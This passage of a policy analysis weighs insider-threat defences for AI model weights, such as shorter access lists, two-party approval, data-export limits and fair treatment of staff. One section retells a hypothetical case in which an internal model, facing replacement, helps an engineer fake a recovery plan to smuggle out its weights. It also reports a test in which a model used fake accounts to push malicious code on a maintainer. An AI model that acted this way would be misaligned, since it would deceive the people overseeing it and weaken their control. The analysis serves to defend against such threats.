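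The formula is less reliable for bribery and coercion, because spies and criminals seek out people with access. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency would approach five people whether 200 had access or only 20. Each person on the shorter list would be ten times as likely to be approached, which could cancel much of the benefit of restricting access. A shorter list would still help somewhat, because the agency would have fewer vulnerable people to choose from and the company could protect each of them better.

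### The cost in research speed

Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.1% would then save $9 million a year on average. If the company spends $1 million a year on each of the 180 people who lose access, removing their access saves more than it costs as long as it wastes less than 5% of their time. The company could justify a larger loss of time if it also counted the harm a stolen model might do to the public.

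The real loss of time may be small. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost all uses of AI, even by developers' own researchers, require no direct access to the weights. Brundage also argues that competition limits the burdens a company can accept, and that a measure that slowed research by 50% would be untenable. The 50% figure is hypothetical, but in this example such a slowdown would cost $90 million a year, ten times what the cut saves.

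*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a more pessimistic post by an employee of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, lists ways strict security slows people down. Researchers wait for approval to run experiments, can't export large results that might reveal something about the weights, and can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. Safety research may suffer most, because much of it involves probing the newest models. But the post is about defenses against the most capable states, and those defenses are far stricter than a shorter access list. It also doesn't measure the delay.

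RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports this distinction. It sets out five security levels for protecting research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two to be a minimal burden and the third to be noticeable. The top two would probably change how the whole organization works, with bans on outside devices and limits on travel. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict measures were burdensome, but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be sharper for methods than for weights, because methods also exist in conversations and people's memories. Restricting who can copy the weights is therefore one of the less burdensome strict measures.

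### When two people share a grievance

Under two-party authorization, a thief needs a willing partner, or a colleague who is careless, deceived or under threat.

If people's motives are independent, willing partners are extremely rare. Among 20 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing in a given year, the chance that at least two are willing is about 1 in 530,000.

A shared grievance removes that independence. Suppose people become willing only after the company breaks a major promise or lays off many of their colleagues, which happens one year in 20. In such a year, each person has a 1 in 500 chance of being willing. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but the chance that at least two are willing in the same year rises roughly twentyfold, to about 1 in 27,000. The rule is still well worth having, since the chance that at least one of the 20 is willing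 to act alone is about 1 in 500 a year.

A thief can also try to recruit a colleague. If each willing person asks one colleague, and 1% of colleagues would agree, the yearly chance that someone finds a partner is about 1 in 50,000. If a shared grievance raises that share to 10%, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000. Someone who feels loyal to the company is also more likely to report the request, which makes asking risky. Fair treatment therefore makes two-party authorization more effective.

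Insiders sometimes conspire. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which draws lessons for nuclear facilities from failures in many kinds of organization, cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. Slides by Bunn mention that Sandia, an American national laboratory, studied major heists and found more conspiracies than insiders acting alone.

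*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds, of which 18% involved two people and 31% involved three or more. These shares probably overstate how common conspiracies are, because investigators each described the largest recent case they had handled, and frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person. Only about half of the accomplices were fellow employees, and many of the others were suppliers or customers.

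The assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is an extreme example of a shared grievance. In June 1984 her government sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh site. That October two of her Sikh bodyguards, one of them a long-standing favorite, conspired to kill her. A rule requiring guards to work in pairs would not have protected her from those two, because they were acting together.

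A developer can reduce this danger by choosing approvers from a different team, with a different manager. That helps if one manager has treated one team badly, but not if a company-wide layoff has angered everyone. The company could temporarily require a third approver after such an event.

Sagan has argued that adding guards can make a facility less secure, because one failure can defeat them all, each may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks when they feel well protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three hypotheses, including the first. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that managers should think carefully about numbers, not that more guards bring no substantial benefit. Similarly, a third approver adds delay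 but little security if they assume that the first two have checked the request.

### Which measures reach which motives

Fair treatment is most effective against revenge because it can remove the motive. Access controls can stop a vengeful employee from copying weights, but they are much less effective against someone who corrupts code they edit as part of their job.

Equity in the company can deter employees from stealing for money if they expect to lose more than they would gain. Unfair treatment may also contribute to such thefts. In ACFE's survey, 45% of fraudsters had experienced trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor review (12%) or the refusal of a raise or promotion (11%). But the survey has no comparison group of honest employees, and the misconduct may have caused some of the poor reviews.

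Good treatment may persuade some employees to stay. When others leave, the company can promptly close their accounts and check the logs for unusual copying. They will still remember the research methods they learned, so the main protection for those methods is to limit how many any one person learns.

Someone acting on conscience needs a way to raise the concern and get an answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at the second of their five levels, among the measures they consider inexpensive. Whistleblower protection offers an alternative to leaking, but it won't satisfy an engineer who believes the public should have the weights, and only access controls can stop that engineer.

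Fair treatment has little effect on coercion, except that people who trust their employer may be more willing to report a threat. A two-person rule makes coercion harder, but determined criminals can threaten both people. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. They took both managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

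An employee recruited by a state may be content at work, so the company has to rely mainly on access controls and vetting. Gekker and colleagues suggest using only parts of the security clearance process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence. A criminal record check is much less useful. Even among the fraudsters in ACFE's survey, 88% had no known history of fraud charges or convictions.

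### A hypothetical theft out of affection for an AI

An employee might also steal a model because they have become attached to it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Marcus, a co-founder and the lead security engineer at an AI company, secretly comes to rely on an internal model for emotional support. The model expresses sadness that the company will probably replace it, and after many sleepless nights Marcus decides to save a copy.

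Marcus uses his administrator access to create a weakness in one of the company's cloud machines, so that large files can leave without setting off an alarm. The company requires two people to approve any transfer of weights, so he invents a disaster-recovery plan that includes copying the model to that machine, and the model helps him make the plan convincing. A colleague who knows him as extremely careful sees only a copy going to approved company equipment and authorizes it. Marcus then moves the weights to his own server. Months later, the company finds that the model was badly misaligned and retires it, but his copy still exists.

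Marcus has no grievance, so fairer treatment would not change his mind. As a co-founder, he presumably also has a lot of equity to lose. The two-party rule fails because his colleague trusts him, not because they collude. A better rule would also require a second person to approve changes to the machine's security settings, which Marcus makes alone. Levy and colleagues recommend approval rules that nobody can bypass, both for moving weights and for changing the isolated environments in which models run.

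A company could also remove part of the motive by promising to keep the weights of retired models. Anthropic made such a promise for its publicly released models in November 2025.

It is unclear how seriously to take this scenario. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank it and four other cases of AI persuasion by risk. The researchers' rankings differed widely, and they disagreed about how effective an emotional bond would be. In one real case, a model tried to manipulate people, though not through affection. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A bystander flagged it as suspicious, and the maintainer refused.

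### The measures side by side

| Measure | Motives it reaches | Acts it covers | Strength of evidence | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | All, but spies and criminals can focus on those who remain | Copying weights | Strong in principle; nobody has measured the effect at developers | Low at first, then rising | Slower work, resentment at losing access |
| Two-party authorization | All, unless both people are willing, coerced or deceived | Copying weights; sabotage, if it covers code and settings | Strong in principle, with known failures | A delay for each request | Careless approvals |
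| Limits on outgoing data, with logs | All | Copying large files, but not memorized secrets | Companies can test it directly | Engineering work and some lost experiments | Distrust, if managers also use the logs to judge people's work |
| Vetting | Mainly recruitment by a state; sometimes money | Any act by someone with a detectable history | Weak | Moderate, or very high if it excludes foreign staff | Shared grievance, if it singles out nationalities |
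| Pay and equity | Money; sometimes a new job | Any act the company is likely to detect | Mostly theory | Very high | Resentment among people who receive less |
| Fair procedures and explanations | Revenge; partly money and a new job | Theft, sabotage, leaks and carelessness | Good for minor misconduct, weak for grave acts | Low | Few, if managers keep their promises |
| Complaint and whistleblowing channels | Conscience and revenge; coercion, if people report threats | Leaks, sabotage and unreported warnings | Indirect | Low to moderate | More resentment, if nobody acts on complaints |

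### The case for spending first on controls

Access controls work even when the company has misjudged an employee's motives or never thought of them, as Marcus's case illustrates. A company can also test these controls by hiring people to attempt a theft, but no comparable test can show that explaining bonuses better prevented one. CERT's survey of 23 organizations, the main evidence offered for positive deterrence, is far too weak to show that fairness measures prevent theft. Bunn and Sagan want employers to address disgruntlement but concede that nobody knows how much it contributes to serious acts such as stealing nuclear material.

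Access controls also take effect faster than fairness measures. A company can cut access from 200 people to 20 in a day, but it may need years to regain the trust of people who think it broke a promise. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that frontier developers' security already falls short of what their most advanced internal models require. If that is right, a company that can easily make such a cut should do so without waiting for staff morale to improve.

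### The case for spending first on fairness

The case for access controls is much weaker for sabotage. Suppose 1,000 people have to edit a company's training code and data, and the other values in the formula stay the same. The yearly chance of sabotage is then 5%. If the company can remove access for only 100 of them without stopping the work, the chance falls to 4.5%. Halving the chance that anyone tries would lower it to 2.5%. Code review by a second person would also help, but poisoned data can be hard to spot. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes a related problem with isolated networks, where a company can tightly limit what leaves but researchers constantly need to bring in large amounts of new data.

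Evidence from nuclear plants also suggests that disgruntlement matters more for sabotage than for theft. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or helped with every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, while disgruntled workers committed many of the known acts of sabotage. Many of these saboteurs apparently wanted to send management a message rather than release radiation.

Controls also depend on people who care enough to use them properly. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had grown tired of checking. The cameras that could have shown what was happening had been broken for months. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the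 building assumed it was construction work. Managers who listened to the guards' complaints might have had the cameras repaired, which fair pay would not have done.

Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are also less likely to report odd behavior or look for security weaknesses. This is plausible, though they cite no measurement of it. In the formula, more reports would lower *s*, the success rate. If better-treated staff reported enough to cut *s* from 50% to 40%, the yearly chance of losing the weights would fall by a fifth, even if nobody became less inclined to steal.

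Treating employees well does not guarantee that they will report a worrying colleague. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Nobody began the process of removing him because it was slow and burdensome and he was about to transfer to another base. A developer that wants warnings has to make them easy to give and act on.

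Many fairness measures cost little. Explaining promotions, answering complaints and keeping promises about computing power compete with access controls more for managers' attention than for money. A company can start on them while its engineers are still closing accounts.
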